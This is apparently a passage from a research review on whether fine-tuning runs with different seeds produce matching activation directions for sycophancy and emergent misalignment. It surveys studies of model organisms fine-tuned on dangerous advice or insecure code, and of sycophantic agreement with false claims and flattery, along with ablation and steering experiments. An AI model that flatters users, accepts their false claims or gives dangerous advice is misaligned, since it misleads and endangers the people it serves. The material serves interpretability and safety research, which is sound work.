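In a bowl-shaped region, the loss never curves downward along the line between two models (dᵀHd is never negative), so the loss at their midpoint is never higher than the average of their two losses. This holds whether the updates are parallel, orthogonal or opposite. The absence of a barrier therefore requires only that the runs stay in a region where the loss curves upward or is flat.

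The formula also implies that averaging should help more when the updates differ more, at least in directions that affect the loss. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in pairs of fine-tuned CLIP models, where averaging helped more when the angle between the two updates was closer to 90 degrees. Successful merging therefore suggests that the updates differ, rather than that they are similar.

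Neyshabur and colleagues' measurements also suggest that fine-tuning updates can point in different directions even when there is no loss barrier between the resulting models. On clip art, a fine-tuned model was at a distance of 157 from the pretrained weights and 178 from another fine-tune. If both fine-tunes had moved equally far, the cosine between their updates was about 0.36. The same calculation gives values from about 0.31 to 0.64 for the other datasets. The models' internal features can differ too. On chest X-rays, the feature similarity between two fine-tunes, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 in an early layer to 0.16 in the last.

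Making runs easier to merge may not make them more similar either. Zhuang and colleagues randomly switched off the adapters in some layers during LoRA training, less often as training went on. In the experiment on textures, this raised the accuracy of the model with averaged factors from 54% to 64%. But when they plotted the weights from different seeds, the weights were not necessarily more similar than in ordinary LoRA.

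The two updates discussed earlier, one with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0) and the other with rows (0, 3) and (0, 4), show how this can happen. They are orthogonal but have the same effect whenever the two input numbers are equal. If the numbers are always equal in the training data, every mixture of the updates also has that effect there, and the barrier is exactly zero. The updates differ on an unusual input such as (2, 0), where the first produces (6, 8) and the second produces (0, 0).

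Two models can have no loss barrier between them even when only one has the trait. Suppose the loss on sycophantic conversations is 2.0 for a base model that isn't sycophantic, 1.3 halfway to its sycophantic fine-tune, and 1.0 for the fine-tune itself. There is no barrier, because the loss falls all the way and never rises above the straight line between the endpoints.

### Measuring a barrier on the trait

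Training loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in a sycophantic conversation have little to do with sycophancy, so the loss could stay flat along a path while the trait disappears in the middle and returns. Juneja and colleagues found something similar. They connected a model that relied on word overlap to one that did not by a curved path with nearly constant MNLI loss, and the loss on HANS rose to a peak along the way. On straight paths between two models that both relied on word overlap, the HANS loss fell toward the middle.

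A trait barrier would measure behavior directly. Let T be the share of a user's false claims that a model accepts. The barrier is the largest value, for any α, of

αT(θ₁) + (1 − α)T(θ₂) − T(θ(α))

The signs are reversed because this barrier measures a drop in the score. If models from two seeds accept 80% and 76% of false claims and the model at their midpoint accepts 50%, the trait barrier is at least 28 percentage points.

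A dip like this would be evidence that the seeds produce sycophancy in different ways. For example, seed 1 might add a signal of strength 4 along one activation direction and seed 2 might add an equally strong signal along another, with the model agreeing with the user whenever either signal exceeds 3. At the midpoint each signal has strength 2, so the model stops agreeing. If both seeds had used the same direction, the signal at the midpoint would still be 4. But the absence of a dip would not prove that the seeds share a direction. If later layers responded to the sum of the two signals, which is still 4 at the midpoint, the model there would be as sycophantic as either seed.

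The test also needs a comparison with a neutral fine-tune like the one described earlier. Mixing seed 1 equally with the neutral model shows how much sycophancy survives when seed 1's update is halved. If that mixture accepts 45% of false claims and the mixture of the two seeds accepts 78%, seed 2's update restores the sycophancy lost by halving seed 1's, so the two updates work together even if they point in different directions. If both mixtures accept about 45%, seed 2 adds no more than neutral training does. If both accept 78%, half of one update is enough to produce the full trait, and researchers would have to repeat the test with weaker updates to find out whether seed 2 contributes.

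## How closely activation directions from different fine-tunes agree

Two runs with nearly orthogonal weight updates can still change a model's activations in much the same way. The clearest evidence comes from *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, which compared 15 seeds at every stage from the weights to the final predictions. Studies of emergent misalignment have mostly compared models trained on different datasets, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of the seed.

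### Fifteen seeds of one adapter

The researchers trained rank-16 adapters in the attention modules of Qwen3-Omni up to layer 32 of 48, along with a linear readout that turned the activations at layer 32 into predictions for 1,000 brain regions. For each of the 105 pairs of seeds, they compared the changes fine-tuning made to the original model.

| What they compared | Average agreement between seeds |
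|---|---|
| Weight updates | 0.026 |
| Change in the output of a single module | 0.151 |
| Change in activations after one layer | 0.355 |
| Change in activations after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| Change in activations at layer 32 | 0.860 |
| Change in predictions | 0.934 |

The last figure is a correlation and the others are cosines. Agreement was high at layer 32 even though fine-tuning had a sizable effect there, with a change 45% as long as the activation itself.

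Updates can have the same effect on the inputs that actually occur but different effects on others, as in the earlier example of two orthogonal updates with the same output. This could explain the rise from 0.026 to 0.151.

Adding up many layers might explain the rest. If each layer contributed a seed-shared part and an independent seed-specific part, adding up N layers would raise the cosine between seeds in the same way as averaging groups of N runs, from c to

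c / (c + (1 − c)/N)

With c = 0.355, this gives 0.81 after eight layers. The researchers' version of the calculation predicted 0.82 to 0.87, but they measured only 0.43 to 0.54. The seed-specific parts therefore do not behave like independent noise, perhaps because each layer processes the changes that earlier layers made.

Another possible reason is that training rewards only what the readout receives at layer 32. Earlier layers can differ between seeds as long as later ones compensate. Suppose the total change must be (4, 0). With seed 1, the first layer adds (3, 2) and the second adds (1, −2). With seed 2, the order is reversed. The two changes have a cosine of −0.12 after one layer but are identical after two. The researchers did not test whether the adapters compensate for one another like this, but agreement did peak at layer 32, then fell to between 0.74 and 0.82 over the remaining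 layers, which had no adapters.

If this explanation is right, the layer matters when comparing chat models. Training a chat model rewards its next-token predictions, so directions from different seeds might agree most closely near the output and less closely in the middle layers, where researchers often extract them.

The researchers also exchanged readouts between seeds, which lowered the score by only 0.001 to 0.002, from about 0.326. Much the same information must therefore lie in the same directions across seeds, because the exchanged readouts would have failed if the relevant information had been rotated into different directions.

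The seed-specific part of the predictions was about a tenth as large as the full predictions, and its correlation with actual brain activity was −0.003, so it contained essentially no useful information. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, proposed that adapters trained on mathematics and programming have "complementary strengths."

There are reasons to expect less agreement between seeds on a behavioral trait than on predicting brain activity. A readout with 1,000 outputs constrains the activations in many ways at once, whereas a model might need only a few directions to become sycophantic. The study also compared the whole change in activations on each input, and part of that change could be a constant shift that fine-tuning adds to the activations on every input. A difference of means cancels such a shift, because it affects sycophantic and honest answers equally. Two seeds could therefore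 agree at 0.86 on the whole change and much less on the sycophancy direction.

### Misaligned models trained on different advice

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared three published model organisms of emergent misalignment. All three are LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Other researchers had trained the adapters, so Nadaf did not control the seeds, which may or may not have differed.

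With a shared component removed, the organisms' activation shifts had an average alignment score of 0.90 over 24 layers, with a range of 0.84 to 0.94. The same procedure gave 0.11 for adapters with random weights.

The random adapters are a much better reference than the chance level for random vectors, which Nadaf puts at 0.014. Before the common component was removed, the random adapters scored 0.16, more than ten times that level. Unrelated changes to the same base model evidently shift its activations in somewhat similar directions. But random adapters have not learned anything, so their score doesn't measure how much agreement any successful fine-tuning would produce.

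Nadaf also looked for a source of the shared direction in the original model. The model wrote an answer to a question, and Nadaf then ran that answer through it twice, once with an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer was the same both times, the difference in activations came from the description of the writer.

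Repeating this for medicine, finance, sports and code produced a four-dimensional subspace for each topic. The average subspace overlap between topics was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The overlap between code and medicine was 0.48, close to the average. Subspaces for writing style overlapped more across topics, at 0.80, but the combined "persona" subspace overlapped only 0.18 with the combined style subspace.

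Nadaf then tested whether emergent misalignment depends on a version of this persona subspace, extracted separately at three layers before any test model was trained.

| Intervention | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned answers | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
| Adding the subspace to the original model's activations | Up to 45.4% misaligned answers | No misaligned answers when adding a random vector |
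| Removing the subspace from a fine-tuned model's activations as it answers | 36% less misalignment | About 2% more when removing a random subspace |
| Removing the subspace from the weight gradients throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% misaligned answers | 26.7% with no removal |

The first row covers three seeds, and none of the 2,100 answers from those models was misaligned. A subspace that Nadaf fixed in advance was therefore enough to block the trait with every seed. This is some of the most direct evidence about seeds and emergent misalignment, but it does not show that the runs shared a direction, because the subspace has four dimensions at each layer and two runs could use perpendicular directions within it.

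As a side effect of the intervention, the share of on-topic answers that gave the bad advice from training also fell from 90% to zero. Nadaf cautions that removing the subspace may have left the model unable to represent any bad character. The random subspace is also an imperfect control, because it probably carried less of the model's normal activity.

The contrast between activations and gradients is less clean than it looks in the table, because the activation experiments trained seven kinds of weight matrix, while the gradient experiments trained only the two kinds that write into the residual stream. The gradient result still makes sense, because projecting the gradients stops those matrices from learning to write directly into the subspace, but they can write something outside it that later layers turn into a signal within it.

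Weight updates give limited information about activation directions. In the three published organisms, the part of the weight update that wrote into the persona subspace was about 0.3% of the total. An activation direction can therefore have a large effect on behavior without standing out among an update's output directions. Two seeds could also have different activation directions for a trait even if their leading output directions had a cosine of 0.99, as in the math experiment.

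### Shared attention heads

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether models with similar misalignment directions also produce those directions with the same components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of bad advice and examined its attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens.

For each fine-tuned model, the researchers computed a misalignment direction at layer 23. They then inserted one attention head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far the activations moved in that direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and ranked the heads by their effect.

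Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001. That baseline treats all heads as equally likely to be chosen, but the three shared heads are all within five layers of the point where Haseeb and Tahir measured the effect, and heads that close may have an unusually large influence on any direction there.

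The heads also affected what the models wrote. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model and sampled answers to nine prompts:

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% misaligned | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% misaligned | 12.5% | 55.3% |
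| Sports advice | 41.7% misaligned | 11.1% | 42.6% |

One experiment tested whether the three shared heads did the same job in each model by moving the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another. It measured how strongly the recipient preferred misaligned to aligned answers in a fixed set. A score of 1 means the donor's heads had as much effect as the recipient's own, and 0 means they had no more effect than the original model's heads.

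The six scores ranged from 0.59 to 1.19. Only the lowest, for medical heads in the financial model, was clearly different from 1, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.81. The other intervals are wide, so those heads may be fully or only roughly interchangeable.

Haseeb and Tahir changed the data between models but probably not the seed, since the saved settings for all three runs list seed 0. If that seed also determined the adapters' starting values, the models started with the same random A matrices. In both Ban and Ji's experiments and the math experiment, a shared A made trained adapters more alike, so it could have contributed to the overlap in heads. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that they have not shown that the same heads recur across independent seeds.

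### Advice and insecure code

Agreement may depend on how similar the training data are. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests an earlier claim by Soligo and colleagues that models with emergent misalignment converge on a common direction. According to Li and colleagues, the claim is based on directions from models trained on different datasets, and most of these directions had cosines above 0.8 with one another.

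The directions come from full fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the cosines are averaged over all layers. The "aesthetic" data consist of unpopular preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Some comparisons use a dataset rewritten as programming tasks with the same content.

| Base model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
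|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

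The format of the fine-tuning data seems to affect how closely directions agree at least as much as its content does. The directions from fine-tuning on dangerous medical advice and on odd taste in music had a cosine similarity of 0.80, though the two datasets have little in common besides being ordinary conversation. Putting the same medical advice into code lowered the cosine similarity to 0.46.

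Li and colleagues also tested the directions by removing them from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3%. They did not try a random direction for comparison, but random subspaces made almost no difference in Nadaf's experiments. The insecure-code direction therefore probably does affect the medical model, although it is unclear why removing it makes the model more misaligned.

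Noise could account for some of the low cosines. Changing the format of the training data reduced misalignment by about half on average. A model that seldom gives misaligned answers provides fewer examples for estimating a direction, and a noisier estimate will have a lower cosine with any other estimate. But noise alone is unlikely to explain a cosine near zero at every layer, particularly when removing the direction more than triples misalignment.

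These results are compatible with the agreement in the other two studies. Nadaf's model organisms and Haseeb and Tahir's models were all fine-tuned on bad advice in a conversational format. Li and colleagues found that the three advice datasets lie close together in the original model's activation space and that insecure code lies much farther away. So the high agreement comes from models trained on datasets that already resemble one another.

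Nadaf's overlap of 0.48 between the persona subspaces for medicine and code is harder to reconcile. It shows that the Qwen model represents a reckless writer similarly in both subjects when an instruction describes the writer that way, but not that training on insecure code makes the model use this representation. The studies also used different models, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with the data.

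### Shared texts and a shared base

Two fine-tuned models can have similar directions even if fine-tuning changed them in unrelated ways. Suppose researchers run the same misaligned and aligned answers through both models. The activation for each answer is the original model's activation plus the change that fine-tuning made. Averaging and subtracting gives

v₁ = v₀ + d₁ and v₂ = v₀ + d₂

Here v₀ is the direction that the same texts produce in the original model, and d₁ and d₂ are the contributions of the two fine-tunes. Both fine-tuned models share v₀. For example, if v₀ is (4, 0, 0), d₁ is (0, 2, 0) and d₂ is (0, 0, 2), the fine-tuned models' directions are (4, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 2). Their cosine is 0.8, even though d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal.

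The original model probably has a large v₀. Answers that recommend crimes contain different words from answers that recommend seeing a doctor, and any competent language model represents that difference, whether or not it would write such answers.

Haseeb and Tahir's directions have this problem because they computed all three from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model. If v₀ dominates, they ranked the heads of all three models against nearly the same direction. The head replacements are better evidence because they changed what the models wrote on their own. They show that the chosen heads matter, even if the shared texts influenced the choice.

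When each model's direction is computed from its own answers instead of from shared texts, the directions can differ partly because the answers cover different topics, such as bad medical advice in one model and world domination in the other. Li and colleagues appear to have used each model's own answers, which could have lowered their cosines. A fair comparison between seeds would use both methods and check whether they agree.

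The studies differ in how they account for the original model:

| Study | What changed between runs | How the original model enters the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* | Seed | All comparisons use changes from the original model |
| Nadaf | Data, and possibly the seed | The comparison uses activation shifts, with random adapters as a reference |
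| Haseeb and Tahir | Data, with the same recorded seed | Head effects are relative to it, but its own direction is not subtracted |
| Li and colleagues | Data and its format, with no seeds reported | Its own direction is not compared |

Subtracting the original model's activations removes v₀ but not every effect of a shared base model, as the score of 0.16 for random adapters showed.

The brain-encoding study also shows how much a base model can contribute. It mapped how much video, audio and text each contributed to the predictions for each brain region. The maps from two seeds correlated at 0.996 or higher. But the original model's maps already correlated at 0.963 to 0.990 with the fine-tuned model's, so most of the agreement between seeds existed before fine-tuning.

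Agreement that comes from the base model is not necessarily an artifact. If fine-tuning makes a model sycophantic by strengthening an existing direction, every seed could use that direction because every seed starts with it. Nadaf's results support an explanation of this kind for emergent misalignment. A high cosine between v₁ and v₂ is not enough to establish such an explanation, because v₀ would produce the same cosine even if fine-tuning had done something else. Researchers also need to show that fine-tuning moves the activations along v₀, or that blocking v₀ prevents the trait.

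### From different datasets to different seeds

When both the data and the seed change, close agreement is good evidence that changing only the seed would leave the direction largely intact. To see why, split a direction of length 1 into three parts at right angles to one another: m, which always recurs; p, which depends on the dataset; and q, which depends on the seed. The expected cosines are:

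| What differs between two runs | Expected cosine | Example with squared lengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data and seed | \|m\|² | 0.5 |
| Seed only | \|m\|² + \|p\|² | 0.8 |
| Data only | \|m\|² + \|q\|² | 0.7 |

Runs with the same data share p as well as m, so they should agree at least as closely as runs with different data and different seeds. They may agree less closely than runs with different data but the same seed, because q could make those runs agree.

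If Nadaf's three organisms had different seeds, their score of 0.90 suggests that repeating one of the fine-tunes with a new seed would give a similar direction. If they had the same seed, some of the 0.90 could come from their shared starting values. Haseeb and Tahir's three models are even weaker evidence, because they all have the same recorded seed.

Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, which may be more informative. They used full fine-tuning, where the seed mainly affects the order of the examples. Two different datasets can't share an example order even with the same seed, so the cosine should be a reasonable lower limit for agreement across seeds on either dataset, except that it may include a contribution from v₀.

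Disagreement between datasets is weak evidence of disagreement between seeds. If the directions for medical advice and insecure code have a cosine near zero, m is small for that pair, but p could still be large. Ten runs on the same insecure code might produce nearly the same direction or ten different ones. In some models, insecure code produces emergent misalignment with only some seeds, so a test would also have to compare runs that learned the behavior to a similar degree.

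Another of Li and colleagues' results suggests that seeds share at least a broad pattern of behavior. They measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the original model's activation space. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts farther from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The distance depends only on the original model and the data, which are the same for every seed. However, the correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so seeds could still differ on individual prompts. Two models could also misbehave on the same prompts while using different activation directions.

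None of the four studies extracted a direction for the same behavioral trait from several runs that differed only in the seed. To do this for sycophancy, researchers using the design described earlier would also need to run the same answers through the original model and subtract v₀ from each direction before taking cosines. They would also need to repeat the comparison at several layers to see whether sycophancy directions converge with depth, as the activation changes did in the brain-encoding study.

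## Whether the shared direction is specific to the behavior

Even if ten copies of a model, fine-tuned to be sycophantic with different seeds, shared a direction, it might not be "the sycophancy direction". Fine-tuning the same model on recipes or code might produce the same direction, in which case it has more to do with fine-tuning in general than with sycophancy. Or "sycophancy" might cover several behaviors with separate directions, so that the shared direction is a blend of them.

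A component common to all fine-tunes makes the directions from different seeds look more similar than their sycophancy-specific parts are. A direction that blends several components can make the seeds look less similar, because two seeds may combine the same components in different proportions.

### Directions that any fine-tuning produces

Altaf's experiments show how much of the agreement between seeds could be generic. He fully fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. Every run used the same optimizer settings and about the same number of training tokens. For each pair of runs, he averaged the subspace overlap between the two runs' top 16 output directions across all matrices.

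| Training data of the two runs | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Instructions and shuffled words | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Chance | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Directions from runs on the same kind of data agreed most closely, so the data influence the direction. But those from runs on unrelated data still overlapped several times as much as expected by chance.

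The generic share of the agreement depends heavily on the base model. In Qwen, the overlap between the two instruction-tuned runs was 0.28 above chance, while the overlap between instruction tuning and training on Wikipedia or code was about 0.17 above chance. Roughly 60% of the agreement between seeds was therefore not specific to instruction tuning. The same calculation gives about 20% for SmolLM2.

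These percentages may be too high, because the second seed in each pair also drew a new sample of data. Two seeds trained on identical examples would probably overlap more, while the overlap between different kinds of data would stay the same.

Altaf also looked for one possible generic component, a push toward common words. He took the leading output direction of one matrix in each Qwen layer and correlated its effect on the likelihood of each next token with how often that token appeared in the training data. Over the last third of the layers, the average correlation was 0.33 for shuffled words, 0.25 for instructions, 0.19 for code and 0.09 for Wikipedia. About 95% of random directions scored below 0.19. He treats this only as a pattern, but it suggests how two unrelated fine-tunes could share a direction.

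Altaf's preference-training experiment, described earlier, is more direct evidence that a shared direction may not be specific to the behavior. The control run, with half of its labels swapped, overlapped the real run almost as much as a run with a second seed did, although the second-seed run also used new training pairs. The second-seed run trained successfully, favoring the better answer in 74% of the test pairs.

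Subspace overlap ignores signs, which may help explain this result. Each training pair pushes the weights in some direction, and swapping its two answers initially reverses the push. The real update adds up these pushes, and the control adds them up with half reversed. Both sums can occupy much the same subspace, even though only the real update contains a consistent preference. A cosine between the whole updates depends on sign, so it might separate models that subspace overlap cannot.

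### A subspace shared by hundreds of tasks

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari et al., 2025) argues that networks with the same architecture learn within a common low-dimensional subspace, largely regardless of the task. Its largest test on language models used 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task. Each adapter has rank 16, so the 500 A matrices for one part of a layer have 8,000 rows in total. The researchers subtracted the average row and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the rows varied most. They did the same for the columns of the B matrices.

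In every layer, 16 or fewer directions held most of the information. Adapters rebuilt from these directions alone still performed well, including adapters for tasks not used to find the directions. Adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did much worse.

Kaushik and colleagues measured how performance depends on the share of variance kept in a test with nine image classifiers, each trained from scratch on a different dataset. They rebuilt each classifier they evaluated from directions found in the other eight:

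| Share of variance kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 56.7% |
| 80% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 80.4% |
| Original classifiers | 81.0% |

The 16 shared directions reported for the language-model adapters may reflect how the adapters were initialized, since 16 is also their rank. If all 500 adapters started from the same random A, the 8,000 rows would cluster around the same 16 starting rows whatever the tasks were, because A hardly moves during training, as Ban and Ji found. The adapters come from a single collection, so a common seed is possible. A common seed would not directly explain the shared directions in B, which normally starts at zero. Kaushik and colleagues also note that LoRA factors are not unique, so their analysis describes the stored factors, not the weight update ΔW.

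Shared starting weights are an even clearer problem in their test of 50 fine-tuned Llama 3 models. They decomposed the full weights after subtracting only an average value for each feature, which leaves most of the pretrained weights in place. The updates Altaf measured in released chat models were 1% to 13% as large as the pretrained weights, or less than 2% in squared length. If the Llama updates were of similar size, a common subspace would mostly reflect the pretrained model.

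A subspace common to 500 tasks cannot identify one trait, even if none of these concerns applies. A sycophancy adapter would probably lie mostly within it, but so would an adapter for translation or spelling correction. They differ in where they lie within the subspace.

The common subspace also increases how similar updates would be by chance. If every update lay in the same 16 dimensions, an absolute cosine of 0.20 between two sycophancy runs would be about what we would expect by chance.

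The trait might even lie mostly outside the common subspace, because that subspace includes only the directions with the most variance. In Nadaf's experiments, for instance, the persona subspace strongly affected behavior but contained very little of the weight update.

### Subtracting an opposite fine-tune

One way to remove generic components, used in contrastive weight steering, is to train a second copy of the model to show the opposite trait, then subtract its update from the first copy's. For sycophancy, the two training files would contain the same prompts, with flattering answers in one and candid answers in the other.

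Suppose an update has three components: a generic one, sycophancy and rudeness.

| Training data | Update | Update from the opposite data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | (5, 1, 0) | (5, −1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Rude answers | (5, 0, 1) | (5, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 2) |

The sycophantic and rude updates have a cosine of 0.96, although the two traits are unrelated. Subtracting the opposite trait's update from each one reduces the cosine to zero. Subtracting a neutral fine-tune's update would also remove the generic component, but it would leave a trait component of 1 instead of 2, with no less random error.

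With LoRA, both runs need the same seed. Write G₊ and G₋ for the gradients on the sycophantic and candid data. If both runs start from the same A, the difference between their first updates is

−η(G₊ − G₋)AᵀA

Subtracting one update from the other cancels what their gradients have in common only if the runs share a seed, because with different seeds each gradient passes through a different AᵀA. Suppose the generic part of each update has length 5 and the trait part has length 1, as in the table. Updates from different seeds are initially almost at right angles, so subtracting them would lengthen the generic part to about 7.1 and the trait part to only 1.4.

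Even after subtraction, the formula for the difference contains AᵀA, so its input directions still depend on the seed. If researchers repeated the procedure with a new seed, the two differences could have a cosine near zero even though both contained only the trait. They would still have to average over seeds to recover the shared input direction. Later in training, the gradients depend on how each model has changed, so the generic parts no longer cancel exactly.

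The method also depends on the choice of opposite. Candid answers may be longer or less enthusiastic than flattering ones, and subtraction keeps any such difference. Using an assistant that contradicts everything the user says as the opposite would probably give a different direction.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B both toward and away from sycophancy. They identified internal units whose activity predicted the behavior, then compared the main directions of variation in those units before and after training. The subspace overlap with the original model was 0.77 after supervised fine-tuning toward sycophancy and 0.80 after fine-tuning away from it, so training in opposite directions moved the model's sycophancy subspace by similar amounts. Part of that movement could be unspecific to the behavior being trained, but checking would require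 comparing the two fine-tuned models with each other.

The overlap stayed at 0.94 when models were trained with DPO, both toward and away from sycophancy. Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO mostly changes how a model uses its existing structure, while supervised fine-tuning alters the structure itself. But DPO also changed the behavior much less, which may partly explain the higher overlap. The models trained toward and away from sycophancy scored 0.37 and 0.34 on one measure, compared with 0.89 and 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning.

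### Agreement and praise have separate directions

Removing generic components leaves a direction for whatever distinguishes the sycophantic data, which may be more than one behavior. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* separates sycophantic agreement with a false claim, genuine agreement with a true one, and exaggerated praise.

The researchers built nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts, and varied independently whether the user's claim was true and whether the answer contained praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so an incorrect answer was unlikely to reflect ignorance. They then computed a difference of means for each behavior in each dataset and compared the main direction across datasets. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the relationship between the directions changed with depth:

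| Layers | Cosine between sycophantic and genuine agreement | Cosine of praise with either |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | About 0.99 | Below 0.2 |
| 25 | About 0.07 | Below 0.2 |
| 30 onward | Moderately higher again | Below 0.2 |

Early layers evidently represent agreement in the same way whether or not the user is right. The same general pattern appeared in four other models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

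This matters for choosing which layer to compare across seeds. In an early layer, two sycophantic fine-tunes might have almost identical directions because both directions represent agreement of any kind. A model that agreed only with true claims would have that direction just as strongly. A comparison around layer 25 would be more specific to sycophancy, at least in this model.

The directions also had separate effects on behavior. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the rates of the other two behaviors changed by at most 1.0 point on average. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and one of the agreement rates by 7.9 points.

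The researchers also removed the subspace for one behavior from the activations and tested whether the directions could still detect each behavior. Detection of sycophantic agreement fell to chance when they removed its own subspace, but this is close to guaranteed because the direction used for detection lies in that subspace. Detection survived in the later layers when they removed the subspace for either of the other behaviors, which is more informative. Steering toward one behavior also still worked after they removed the subspaces for the other two.

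### Different kinds of agreement

Sycophantic agreement can be divided further into giving in to a user about a fact and giving in about an opinion. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared the two in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In each conversation, the assistant first corrected a false claim or took a neutral position, and the user then pushed back. They computed a direction for each kind of sycophancy and trained linear classifiers to detect each kind from the activations. A classifier score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

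| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the factual and opinion directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual classifier, on factual and opinion cases | 0.98 and 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.61 |
| Opinion classifier, on opinion and factual cases | 0.93 and 0.87 | 0.92 and 0.70 |

Gemma has roughly one direction for both kinds of sycophancy, while Llama has two. Steering supports this. In Llama, the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, but the factual direction changed it by only 19. The number of components that make up sycophancy therefore seems to depend on the model. Baez and colleagues averaged their results over five seeds, but those seeds repeated the analysis on the same released models, so the results don't show what would happen if the models were fine-tuned again with a new seed.

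Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive instead. They used system prompts to make Gemma-2-9B play people who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, along with a neutral person. The model responded as each character to the same 948 situations, such as a manager asking an employee to approve misleading results.

Before any subtraction, the activations for two characters in the same situation had a cosine of about 0.99, because the situation accounted for nearly everything. Jain and colleagues therefore subtracted the neutral character's activation in the same situation, which is the counterpart in activations of subtracting a neutral fine-tune. The average differences then had these cosines at layer 18:

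- 0.87 between warmth and conflict avoidance
- 0.75 between warmth and approval-seeking
- 0.63 between approval-seeking and conflict avoidance

About 40% of the variance lay along directions that all three characters shared almost exactly. Jain and colleagues interpret this as a common sycophancy component. The shared component could also contain something more general, such as playing a character with strong social motives. Testing a rude or boastful character would help separate these possibilities.

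A linear classifier could identify the character perfectly from the activations, but it may have been detecting only the different prompts. Without any character prompt, when only the situations suggested the motive, a classifier still distinguished the three modes 96.7% of the time. The situations also differed in wording, so this result does not prove that the model has three distinct kinds of motive.

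Removing each mode's main directions had little effect. Jain and colleagues removed up to 32 directions at one layer and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions. After allowing for the effect of removing random directions, the change was less than 7% of the change from deleting the layer's whole output. They conclude that the model represents the modes redundantly. The effect may also have been small because they intervened at only one layer and the last token, so information at earlier tokens could still reach later layers.

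Adding eight directions reproduced 98% of the shift toward approval-seeking, but only 40% of the shift toward conflict avoidance, with very large variation between situations. Directions can therefore summarize a mode well without the model depending on them, so finding them again with a second seed would not show that both models rely on them.

### When two seeds learn different mixtures

Suppose a training file contains answers that agree with false claims and answers that praise the user. Let a be the direction for sycophantic agreement and p the direction for praise, each of length 1 and exactly the same for every seed. Seed 1 produces a model that mostly agrees, and seed 2 produces one that mostly praises:

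v₁ = 4a + p and v₂ = a + 4p

If a and p are at right angles, the dot product is 4 + 4 = 8 and each direction has a length of √17. The cosine between the two "sycophancy directions" is 8/17, or about 0.47, even though both components are perfectly stable. A test that counted either behavior as sycophancy could give the two models the same score.

The result depends on how similar the components are. If their cosine is ρ, the cosine between the seeds is

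(8 + 17ρ) / (17 + 8ρ)

The cosines measured in released models give an idea of the range, assuming that they stay the same after fine-tuning:

| Components that the seeds mix 4:1 and 1:4 | Cosine between components | Cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and opinion sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B | −0.11 | 0.38 |
| Agreement and praise, if exactly at right angles | 0 | 0.47 |
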